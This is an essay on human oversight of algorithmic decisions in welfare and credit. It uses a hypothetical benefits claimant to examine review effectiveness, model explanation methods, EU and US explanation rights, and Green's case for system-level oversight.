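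Suppose a claimant at the benefits agency is a warehouse worker whose employer became insolvent. She went unpaid for three months, and in the fourth the insolvency administrator paid her all four months' wages at once. She qualifies under the agency's regulations, which count wages in the months they were earned. But the form records only what she received each month, not the period each payment covers, so her record shows nothing for three months and then a large sum. Most earlier claimants with this pattern had started a well-paid job and no longer qualified, so the model gives her a score above the threshold. She becomes one of the 20,000 even though the model's inputs are accurate and its prediction is right for most people who share them.

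An official can do things for her that the model cannot. He can notice that the pattern is odd and ring her to ask about it. When she sends the administrator's letter, he can recognise that it matters even though it wasn't requested on the form. He can then divide the payment by four, find that each month falls below the limit, and pay her.

The agency could add a field for back pay, which would help the next claimant in her position but not someone whose money arrived irregularly for another reason. The agency also cannot count on the model to flag such cases. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends that a welfare system alert an official when, for example, income records conflict with what a claimant declared. But it warns against assuming that systems will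 refer unusual cases to a person, because they often cannot assess their own limits. The warehouse worker's figures match the tax office's, so there is no conflict to detect.

Brazil's INACIA system, which Metikoš and van Domselaar describe, uses a language model to assess the legal merits of cases and gives specific reasons for each result. A system of that type could in principle read the administrator's letter. The claim that only a person can take account of an unforeseen fact therefore holds for the agency's scoring model, but may not hold for all software.

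The argument would be stronger if the regulations counted wages in the month they were paid but let officials make exceptions for hardship. The refusal would then follow the ordinary rule, and a count of the model's errors might not include it. To pay the claimant, an official would have to decide that the income limit exists to exclude people with enough to live on, and that someone who owes three months' rent does not have enough. The official would be deciding whether the rule should apply to her, and past outcomes cannot settle that question.

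Binns recognises that this freedom has drawbacks. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and agencies may apply human judgment unevenly. Another claimant with the same back pay might get an official with less time, or write a less persuasive letter, and remain without benefits.

### Dignity

Jones finds an argument from dignity behind Europe's right to a human in the loop. It assumes that the state should treat people as individuals who can speak for themselves, and that it fails to do so when it leaves a serious decision about them entirely to a machine. If both assumptions hold, a human should take part in the decision even when the machine would reach the same result.

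The second assumption is disputable. Jones contrasts the European approach with an American one that promotes full automation on the grounds that computers are fair and objective. Someone who shares that view might find a clerk's prejudice more degrading than a formula that applies to everyone. Huq, however, quotes research in which some people found "the very idea of an algorithmic system making an important decision" unfair. Their reaction does not show that a machine's decision wrongs them.

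A reviewer must also meet a demanding standard to respect the claimant's dignity. An official who approves the refusal in thirty seconds, without opening the administrator's letter, gives her none of the attention that dignity requires. An official who hears her out may respect her dignity but still leave her without money by misreading the regulations.

### The right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that US law should give individuals a right to challenge AI decisions. Recent American proposals had concentrated on governing whole systems in advance, and Kaminski and Urban want the individual right in addition to such controls. Building on due process, they argue that people should be able to dispute significant decisions about them, whether or not software made or shaped those decisions.

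Lawmakers who create such a right have to choose between precise rules and open standards, and decide whether to guarantee only a procedure or a substantive entitlement as well. These two choices produce the four models of contestation that Kaminski and Urban describe. A procedural rule might require the benefits agency to answer every challenge within 14 days, while a procedural standard might require it to reconsider fairly. A substantive rule might require the agency to spread back pay over the months in which the claimant earned it, while a substantive standard might forbid refusals that are unreasonable in the claimant's circumstances. A deadline alone would do little for the warehouse worker, because the agency could reply promptly and refuse her again.

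Contestation is useful for correcting errors, but Metikoš and van Domselaar explain that some theories also value it for its own sake, as a way of respecting the person who objects. Those theories differ on whether officials owe her that respect as a rational agent who can argue her case or as a member of a community whose relationships with others matter. A challenge to one decision may also help other people, because it can uncover systemic errors, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes forms of a group right to contest AI systems, which might let claimants with back pay challenge the missing field together.

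None of this requires a person to make the original decision. The agency could send all 100,000 refusals automatically and still respect a right to contest, as long as claimants could understand the letter and reach someone with the power to reverse the refusal.

### Huq's objection and the replies

Huq considers several grounds for a right to a human decision, including overall accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the demand for individual treatment. He concludes that none of them justifies the right in general, partly because human minds are opaque too, and a claimant cannot inspect an official's thinking any more than a model's weights. People also design and deploy every model, so the dispute is about when humans take part. In an earlier article, Jones likewise argued that humans will always be in the loop and that law should guide how organisations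 design automation.

The objection is strongest where human judgment does measurable harm. Huq recalls that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under community pressure, it went back to human choices, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Officials may also be biased, and their biases can differ from one official to the next. Suppose unaided officials at the benefits agency would wrongly refuse 30,000 people a year, compared with the model's 20,000. A right to a human decision would then leave 10,000 more eligible people a year without benefits.

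In place of that right, Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. He limits his argument to high-volume decisions with enough past data for good predictions, including decisions on welfare claims. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 80% of the claimants it gives an 80% chance of not qualifying should turn out not to qualify.

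A model can be calibrated in this sense and still wrongly refuse many people. If the agency's model gave each of the 100,000 refused claimants an 80% chance of not qualifying, it would be perfectly calibrated for that group, and 20,000 eligible people would still go unpaid. The model's prediction is right for most people with the warehouse worker's record, so she could not complain about its calibration, but she still needs someone to read her letter. Huq himself recounts a real case of this kind, from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because of an automated background check, and the error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Her case doesn't prove that officials outperform machines on average, but it does show why an accurate system still needs a way to reach a person.

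Officials may rationalise their decisions after the fact, and a model's explanation may be, as Metikoš and van Domselaar put it, a plausible approximation of how the system works. But at a hearing before a human official, the claimant can question him, put a new fact to him and demand an answer to it. The official's written reasons also commit the agency to a ground that a court can test.

*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) rejects the underlying trade-off, arguing that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation projects that they would be better off. This argument is persuasive against an agency that offers faster payment to claimants who waive their right to appeal, but less so against the comparison of error rates, because the additional 10,000 people whom officials would wrongly refuse are also vulnerable.

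Given Huq's objection, the general claim that people decide better than machines needs evidence. The objection does not defeat the rights to be heard and to contest a decision, since a claimant can use both after a machine has decided, and even Huq's alternative requires a court to hear complaints. Individual justice remains a good reason to let officials make exceptions, but not to have them decide all 1,000,000 claims from scratch. Dignity remains a reason to give people access to someone who will listen, but it gives us no way to calculate how many additional wrong refusals that access would justify.

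### Choosing a role for the human

Crootof and colleagues support human involvement only under certain conditions. They take no collective position on whether people or machines should decide, and they disagree about how useful algorithms are, but they agree that regulators add people carelessly. They call this mistake the MABA-MABA trap, after lists from the 1950s that set out what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A regulator adds a person to do what an algorithm does badly and expects their strengths to combine, but the combination creates new problems. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, they warn that human slowness may hold up the algorithm while the algorithm's speed and inflexibility may prevent the human from making an informed decision.

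Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the human and the machine as one system, starting by stating clearly what the human is there to do. They distinguish nine roles, which the table applies to the benefits agency.

| Role | What it could mean at the agency | Does it depend on catching the model's errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Reversing wrong refusals, allowing for unusual situations such as back pay, and countering bias | Yes |
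| Resilience | Stopping the model or taking over when it breaks down | Partly; the official must notice a breakdown, but not every wrong refusal |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons that make a decision legitimate | Partly; reasons for a wrong refusal justify little |
| Dignitary | Listening to the claimant and treating her as an individual | No |
| Accountability | Answering for the decision | No |
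| Stand-in | Representing human values, or showing that the agency has taken some precaution | No |
| Friction | Slowing the process down | No |
| Warm body | Keeping a job in human hands | No |
| Interface | Helping claimants deal with the system | No |

Officials have to split their working hours among the roles. An official who spends forty minutes listening to one claimant cannot use that time to look for errors in other files. An agency that never chooses a role for its officials can also excuse failure in one by pointing to another. It might admit that they reverse few wrong refusals but say that they give claimants a person to talk to.

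Experiments on error detection test how well officials fill the corrective role, and also test the parts of the arguments from due process, individual justice and contestation that promise more correct decisions. If officials missed most wrong refusals, the agency could no longer present their review as a safeguard for the 20,000. The claim that the warehouse worker deserves a hearing would still stand, because it depends on other facts, such as whether she can reach an official and whether he reads her letter.

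### The EDPS's conditions

The EDPS considers human involvement effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, it sets out four necessary conditions. Three resemble the legal standards for reviewers: a means to override the output, enough information to evaluate it, and real freedom to override when appropriate. The fourth is that the official has fitting intentions, such as a commitment to fair and unbiased decisions.

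Intentions matter because an official may be able to help the warehouse worker but not want to. He is unlikely to call her if his manager judges him by the number of files he closes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and benefit records to recover alleged overpayments, performance targets prioritised the number of debt notices over their accuracy. According to the EDPS, many employees processed the notices without proper review.

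People with formal authority to override an algorithm can also lack it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's public employment service could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories. The EDPS reports that the advisers had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

The EDPS therefore expects organisations, not only individual reviewers, to create the right conditions for review. They should give officials enough time, train them on examples of the system's failures and protect those who override it. When a decision is not urgent, officials might record their own judgment before seeing the model's output. The EDPS also describes X-ray screening software that inserts images of fictional threats to keep screeners alert and gives them immediate feedback. The benefits agency could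 do the same with invented claims whose correct outcomes it knows, and so measure its officials' hit rate and false-reversal rate.

The EDPS does not accept even good oversight as an excuse for using a defective system, and it wants authorities to prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights. For systems that remain in use, the condition about information is hard to meet. The administrator's letter explains the warehouse worker's income, but the official cannot tell from it why the model gave her a high score, or whether back pay was the only reason.

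## The case for explaining the model to the person who decides

The argument for explaining models to gatekeepers is that an official who doesn't know the grounds for a refusal has no good way of deciding when to use his authority to override it. The administrator's letter is enough to discount the warehouse worker's high score if back pay was the only reason for it, but if something else in her record also counted against her, the official should look at that before he decides.

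### Obeying or guessing

Suppose officials receive the agency's 100,000 refusals as a bare list. They know that one in five is wrong but not which ones, so they can only uphold every refusal or reverse some at random. If they reverse 20,000 at random, about 4,000 of the reversals will go to people who qualify and 16,000 to people who do not. The hit rate (*h*) and the false-reversal rate (*f*) are then both 20%, and they stay equal however many refusals the officials reverse at random. Review beats guessing only when *h* is higher than *f*, which requires information that separates wrong refusals from right ones.

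An official with the claimant's whole file and an hour to read it could decide the claim himself and compare his answer with the model's, without knowing how the model works. An explanation matters more when he has less time. If he can see which two or three entries pushed the claim over the threshold, he can check just those in ten minutes.

He also needs reasons he can defend. When he overrides a score that comes without an explanation, he sets his own opinion against a number that looks objective, and his manager may ask what information he has that the model didn't use. With an explanation, he can write in the file, "Irregular income lowered her score, and this letter accounts for it." If he sees the same doubtful reason in several files, he can report it to someone who can change the model.

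This argument assumes that the explanation accurately describes what the model did, and that officials who receive it reverse more wrong refusals without reversing many more right ones. Only experiments can establish the second assumption.

### What a developer must tell a deployer

Under the current text of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*). The developer must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must cover the system's performance for particular groups of people and the input data it needs.

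This information can help an official even if it contains nothing about an individual claimant. If the developer knew that the model was less accurate for people with irregular pay, it would have to tell the benefits agency. An official who had read that warning would be more cautious about the warehouse worker's score.

The Article requires less explanation of individual scores. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a developer could argue that it need not give reasons for each refusal. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the Act, links several points of Article 13 to explanation techniques, but presents the techniques only as practices that can help developers comply.

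The developer also owes the information to the agency, not to the individual official. The official depends on the agency to pass it on as part of the training and support that the Act requires for overseers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the developer's duty takes effect on the same postponed dates as the Act's rules on human oversight.

### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

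In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gives developers of medical software an incentive to let clinicians check its recommendations. The Act excludes some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, which frees its developer from the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. One of the four conditions is that the developer must intend clinicians to be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A developer that cannot meet this condition may still sell the software, but as a regulated device.

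The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance on the exemption, dates from 29 January and replaced a version from earlier that month. It is not binding, and developers may find other ways to make independent review possible. The FDA recommends that they give clinicians:

- the purpose of the software, and the clinicians and patients it is meant for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and what quality they must have
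- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the method, including the data and the results
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, with any missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

The FDA recommends explaining software to the clinicians who use it, even if it is complex or proprietary. It also warns against overloading clinicians with information and suggests putting what matters most to the decision first. In one of its examples, software lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. The clinician can see which practice guidelines the software applies, how the patient's details match them, and whether any expected information was missing from the medical record.

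Information about missing inputs would have helped the official at the benefits agency. If he had seen a note beside the warehouse worker's score that the system had no data on which period each payment covered, he would have known to ask about that, even if he knew nothing else about the model.

Software that advises on critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot qualify, however well its developer explains it, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the advice independently. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or a stroke therefore remains a medical device. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people must act urgently and cannot adequately consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA has moved this limit from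 one condition for qualifying to another without changing its overall approach. The FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

An official who has thirty seconds to review a benefits claim is under time pressure similar to that of an emergency. By the FDA's reasoning, an explanation makes review independent only if the reviewer has time to use it. The exemption also requires the reader to be a professional, so software that gives the same kind of advice directly to patients or their carers counts as a device.

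### What the affected person can demand

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to a solely automated decision a separate right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Before the Court of Justice ruled on the phrase, AlgoSoc (2024), a research project on algorithms in society, noted that stakeholders still disagreed over how much the affected person should know, despite an extensive academic literature.

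The Court decided the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Vienna court that heard the dispute, the information she received, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

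The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. He listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He added a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify all this.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable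 her to understand the decision and challenge it.

A company cannot use its system's complexity as a reason to avoid this duty. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the affected person may see.

The expert's list would suit someone who can recalculate the score, such as an auditor or a well-trained official, but the Court had in mind someone deciding whether to complain. A deployer could therefore comply with the judgment and still leave its staff without the detail they need to check the model.

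A claimant can rely firmly on Article 15(1)(h) only against solely automated decisions, so her position is weaker once an official properly reviews each refusal. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, even if a person made the final choice. Someone who suffers a legal or similarly significant effect, and considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give her that right.

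Since 1976, a US statute has given applicants who are refused a loan the right to specific reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the statute, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Because the right is in the statute, a regulator cannot abolish it by withdrawing guidance on algorithms. But the regulation does not require the lender to explain the model to the loan officer.

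The most detailed account of the GDPR duty to explain comes from draft guidelines that the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, issued in April 2026. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes two levels of explanation. Organisations should explain the process in general terms to everyone, usually before a decision. On request, they should also tell an individual which data they used in the decision, how much each factor weighed, and what intermediate scores or categories the algorithm produced.

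PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the draft also gives an example of a badly worded explanation, in which a lender tells an applicant that he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The AP would have the lender say that the size of the requested loan was the most important factor. The AP planned to publish final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's notice for its May workshop, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

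Organisations may not know that they owe an explanation. In October 2026 the AP reported on 29 Dutch debt collection agencies, some of which used algorithms and social media to estimate whether people could pay. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that some decisions were fully automated and that agencies often did not know which rules applied. The AP wants the agencies to have a person look at every decision with major consequences and to explain their algorithms clearly to debtors.

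### A score that an official can read

The simplest way to explain a model is to use one that people can read directly. The AP's draft counts small decision trees, short rule sets and small regression models in this group. Its example, as reported by PPC Land, is a formula for house prices in Groningen that starts at €100,000 and adds €5,000 for each square metre. Such a model is readable because each input has a proportional effect, always in the same direction, and few inputs interact.

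The benefits agency could use a model of this kind. Suppose it starts every claimant at 0.20, adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each relevant entry, and refuses the claim if the total is above 0.50. For the warehouse worker, who had worked for the same employer for years, the calculation is:

| Entry | Effect on the score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| Irregular income | +0.25 | 0.45 |
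| Three address changes, at 0.05 each | +0.15 | 0.60 |
| Long employment | −0.05 | 0.55 |

The official can now see that irregular income was not the only ground for the refusal, which the administrator's letter left unclear. Her address changes also raised the score. But without the 0.25 for irregular income she would have scored 0.30, so the letter undermines the refusal even if the address changes still count.

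He can also see that her score, 0.55, was only just over the threshold. If the model is well calibrated, about 45 in every 100 claimants with that score qualify for payment, compared with 20 in every 100 refused claimants overall, so he has a reason to spend more time on her file than on one with a score of 0.95.

### Explaining a model that nobody can read

Many models have too many interacting inputs for anyone to follow the calculation. Developers then use a second program to estimate what mattered. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, does this for one decision at a time:

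1. It makes many altered copies of the claimant's record, for example with steady income or with two address changes.
2. It runs each copy through the model and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to these scores, and the weights in that formula become the explanation.

The resulting feature attribution approximates the model's behaviour around this one claimant. Someone has to decide which copies count as similar, and a different choice can change the weights.

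Shapley values are another form of feature attribution. They come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them as a way of dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the inputs take the place of the players, and the software divides the difference between a reference score and the claimant's score. For input *i*, the value is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

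The sum covers every set *S* of inputs that does not include *i*. There are *n* inputs in total, and |S| of them are in the set. The term *v(S)* is the score when the inputs in *S* have the claimant's own values and the others have reference values, so the last bracket is the change in the score when input *i* is added to the set. The fraction weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

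In the agency's simple model the order makes no difference, so with the starting value as the reference score, the Shapley values match the amounts in the table. Now suppose the agency uses a more complicated model, in which irregular income alone adds 0.15, the three address changes alone add 0.05, and the two together add 0.40. If income joins first, it contributes 0.15 and the address changes contribute the remaining 0.25. If the address changes join first, they contribute 0.05 and income contributes 0.35. The averages are 0.25 for income and 0.15 for address changes, the same as in the simple model.

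The official would see the same explanation for two different models. With no address changes, the warehouse worker would score 0.40 under the simple model but 0.30 under the complicated one. The official cannot reliably subtract a factor's attribution from the total to find what the score would have been without that factor, unless he knows that the model just adds the effects together.

A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly. The software changes the inputs and reruns the model, looking for a small change that reverses the outcome. In the simple model, if the warehouse worker had one address change instead of three, her score would be 0.45 and her claim would succeed. It would also succeed with two, because her score of 0.50 would not be above the threshold. With steady income and three address changes, her score would be 0.30.

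All these counterfactuals are true, but they would lead the official to check different things. If the software shows only the one about addresses, he may go through her address history and never ring her about her pay. The designer of the search has to choose which inputs may change and which result to display.

A well-chosen counterfactual can show that a decision relied on something that should not count. PPC Land describes a Finnish case from the AP's draft in which a man asked why a lender had automatically refused him a loan. He learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman or had Swedish as his mother tongue. An official who saw this before the refusal went out would have had a strong reason to stop it and a reason to question the lender's other decisions.

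### Written reasons from a language model

A language model can turn any of these results into prose. The agency might give it the figures from the table and ask for a paragraph an official can read quickly. Someone can then check the paragraph against the figures.

The text is harder to rely on when a language model assessed the claim itself and the official asks it why. The model produces its answer as it does any other text, by predicting a plausible continuation. In its draft, the AP does not accept such an answer as an explanation under the GDPR, reasoning that a language model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. In the AP's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show how the system reached the answer.

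A language model's fluent reasons could mislead an official if they fit the file well. The model might write that it recommended refusing the warehouse worker because her latest income was above the limit, when her address changes had been decisive. The official could check the income, find the figure accurate and uphold the refusal without looking at the address changes.

The AP has a similar concern about other opaque models. According to PPC Land, its draft concludes that no technique yet seems to explain these models well enough for automated decisions, so organisations must establish before deploying one whether they will be able to explain its decisions. The draft also cites an interdisciplinary study which found that, even for partly explainable models, no available technique explains a decision completely enough to give the individual control over it. Organisations may have to add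 information about the context.

The AP wrote these conclusions about explanations for affected people, but they also apply to officials, who cannot act on reasons that no technique can recover. The agency could choose a readable model instead, even if it is slightly less accurate. If the readable model wrongly refused 21,000 people instead of 20,000, officials would need to reverse at least 1,000 more wrong refusals to make up the difference.

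### What the official still cannot see

Even a perfect breakdown of the warehouse worker's score would not show whether her record was accurate. The model adds 0.15 for three address changes whether she moved three times or a clerk entered one move three times. The official has to ask her or look at the original documents to find out which happened, but the breakdown at least shows him that this part of her record is worth checking.

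He also cannot learn from the breakdown whether address changes should count. Suppose she left her flat when her wages stopped, stayed with two friends in turn and then rented a room. The record of three moves is accurate, but they followed from the same unpaid wages that made her income irregular, so the model has counted one misfortune against her twice. Address changes may still predict ineligibility across a million claims. They may also be more common among tenants and young people, so using them could disadvantage those groups.

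Even if the official ignores the moves in her claim, the model will still count 0.15 against the next claimant who has moved three times.

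## The case for overseeing the system instead of each decision

Whoever controls the benefits agency's model could stop it from counting address changes against anyone. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments should rely mainly on controlling the whole system as a safeguard. In his view, human reviewers usually fail at their assigned task, and their presence makes bad systems easier to defend.

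### What 41 policies ask of people

Green collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial American uses of risk scores, in criminal justice and child welfare.

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Twelve of them let a person ask for human intervention after a machine has decided. Another fourteen documents, only one of them a law, stress that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm. Ten of the fourteen are the papers on risk scores, so this group mostly shows how developers, agencies and courts defend a tool that critics have already attacked. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely. Green finished his survey before the EU adopted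 the AI Act, so the numbers are out of date, though legislators still use all three approaches.

Each approach works only if the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one. Green concludes from the experimental research that people usually cannot, which he calls the first flaw in the policies. The second flaw is that even a safeguard that doesn't work can persuade people that a system is safe.

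### How a failed safeguard protects a faulty system

Suppose a journalist asks the benefits agency why its model refuses 20,000 eligible people a year, and the agency replies that an official checks every refusal. That reply may be true, and may satisfy the journalist, even if the officials overturn almost none of the refusals. Without those checks, the agency would have had to defend the model.

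Green finds similar reasoning in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the program's errors and about due process, but let judges consult its scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences. If the court doubted the program's accuracy, he argues, it should have kept the scores away from judges until they were more accurate.

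Having a human reviewer also lets an agency describe its system in two incompatible ways. Austria's public employment service has an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. The service promoted the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public raised concerns, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. If such a system causes harm, the blame tends to fall on the staff and not on the managers who chose the algorithm.

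Better training or software might make reviewers more effective, and Green wants researchers to keep trying. He doubts this will be enough, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to find the mistakes. That argument isn't conclusive, because a reviewer who predicts worse than the model on average may still have information it lacks. The official in the warehouse worker's case can correct her claim because he has a letter that the model never received.

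Green also argues that even reviewers who caught every error could not justify an algorithm with an unjust purpose. Many critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, which would become more effective if officers discarded the false matches.

### Proving the case before using the model

For high-stakes decisions, Green wants an agency to justify its plan in writing and then obtain public approval before it starts. He does not want governments to give up algorithms or let them run without people.

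The written justification must first show that an algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses cross a "red line" and are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, Green considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the specific task, and outsiders can examine its code, training data and development process. Higher-stakes decisions require stronger evidence.

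| Need for discretion | Trustworthiness | Green's default | Possible example at the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | People decide; an algorithm assists only if research shows a benefit | Applying the income limit with the present model |
| Low | High | The algorithm decides, with light supervision | Checking a claimant's age against a reliable register |
| High | Low | People decide alone | Granting hardship exceptions with the present model |
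| High | High | People decide; an algorithm assists only if research shows a benefit | Granting hardship exceptions with help from a well-tested forecast of rent arrears |

One refusal in five is wrong, so the agency could not show that the system is trustworthy by reporting that only 2% of all claims end in a wrongful refusal. It would also have to show that the model predicts eligibility. If the developer trained the model on past refusals, it may instead predict which claims officials would have refused, including by mistake. Specialists would need to fully investigate a sample of claims, including refusals that nobody appealed, to measure the model's real error rate.

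The justification must also include evidence that people can do what the agency expects of them. In 2022 Green found no policy that required testing this before a system went into use. He suggests testing lay people first, because experiments with them are quick, and then the practitioners who will do the job.

Suppose the agency promises that its reviewers will reverse half of the wrong refusals. Specialists investigate 1,000 past refusals and find that 200 were wrong. The reviewers then assess the same 1,000 without knowing the specialists' findings, using the screens and the time they would have at work. They reverse 60 of the 200 wrong refusals (a hit rate of 30%) and 40 of the 800 right ones (a false-reversal rate of 5%). At these rates, if the agency refuses 100,000 people a year, 14,000 wrong refusals would remain instead of the promised 10,000, and 4,000 people who do not qualify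 would be paid. In a sample of this size, chance could move the hit rate by about six percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the shortfall from the promised 50%.

Green would stop the system at this point. He accepts an algorithm only if trials suggest both that people can perform the promised oversight and that the algorithm improves their decisions. An algorithm can meet the second condition but fail the first. If unaided officials would wrongly refuse 30,000 people, as in the earlier comparison, officials using the model would wrongly refuse 16,000 fewer, even though they are poor reviewers. Abandoning the model could therefore harm many claimants. The agency could give officials more time and repeat the trial, or drop its promise and ask the public to approve a system whose reviewers catch 30% of wrong refusals.

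Some defenders of human review also want proof that reviewers help. A researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine about the draft AI Act accepted that human oversight can work, but wanted the Act to require randomised controlled trials for high-risk applications, and argued that nobody should use a system in its current form if reviewers could not prevent its biases. The Act as adopted does not require such trials. The EDPS considers oversight effective only if it improves outcomes. Given the results of the agency's trial, all of them would reject its promise of 50%. They differ on what a successful trial would establish, since Green would still ask whether the system's purpose is acceptable and whether the public has approved it.

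Amsterdam's experience suggests that evidence can stop a system even after heavy investment. The city's Smart Check model used 15 data points to flag welfare applications for further investigation by an employee. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city promised to decide after a pilot whether this way of working was better for citizens. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, early tests revealed bias and the city revised the model. Some biases remained when the city piloted it on real applications, including one against women, so the city scrapped the model even though an employee checked the applications it flagged. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported the story for MIT Technology Review in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

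### Asking the public

Green wants the public or an elected body to review the agency's justification after the agency writes it. For national agencies he recommends the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final version responds to them. This would bring public participation to decisions about algorithms, which Citron found was missing when programmers turned rules into code.

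A welfare charity might point out that the benefits agency's form has no space for the period a payment covers. The agency could then add the field before anyone like the warehouse worker lost money. But notice-and-comment leaves the final decision to the agency, so it gives the public less power than a vote by elected representatives.

Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. In February 2025 the council approved automatic licence-plate readers six to three. Cambridge Day's *Cambridge wants surveillance tech paused until company addresses fears* (2025) reports that councillors grew worried about federal surveillance and asked in September for a reassessment before the police deployed the readers. In October they learned that the readers were already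 running, and unanimously asked for them to be turned off.

According to the City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025), the city removed all 16 readers late that month. In late November, technicians from the supplier, Flock Safety, installed two more without the city's knowledge, to complete an old work order. Cambridge Day (2025) reported that, according to the police commissioner, the police discovered them only on the day of a December committee meeting. The city removed these two as well and ended the contract. Public oversight got the readers taken down, but the council also needed reliable information about what its police and their supplier were doing.

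### Bans, audits, group complaints and reopened cases

Other forms of institutional oversight can work with or without Green's two stages. A ban is the simplest, because nobody has to prove that a particular decision was wrong. American jurisdictions had already banned or suspended some police uses of facial recognition and predictive policing when Green wrote. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain forms of social scoring, with or without a human reviewer. But the Act's ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. It exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime, so a person's involvement can still affect whether a system is lawful.

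An independent audit can find a pattern that no single file reveals. In 2018 the supervisory body for Sweden's Social Insurance Agency concluded that a model for predicting fraud in parental benefits did not treat applicants equally. *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports (2024), explains that the agency rejected the finding and refused to release the data, but the supervisory body disclosed the same dataset under freedom of information law.

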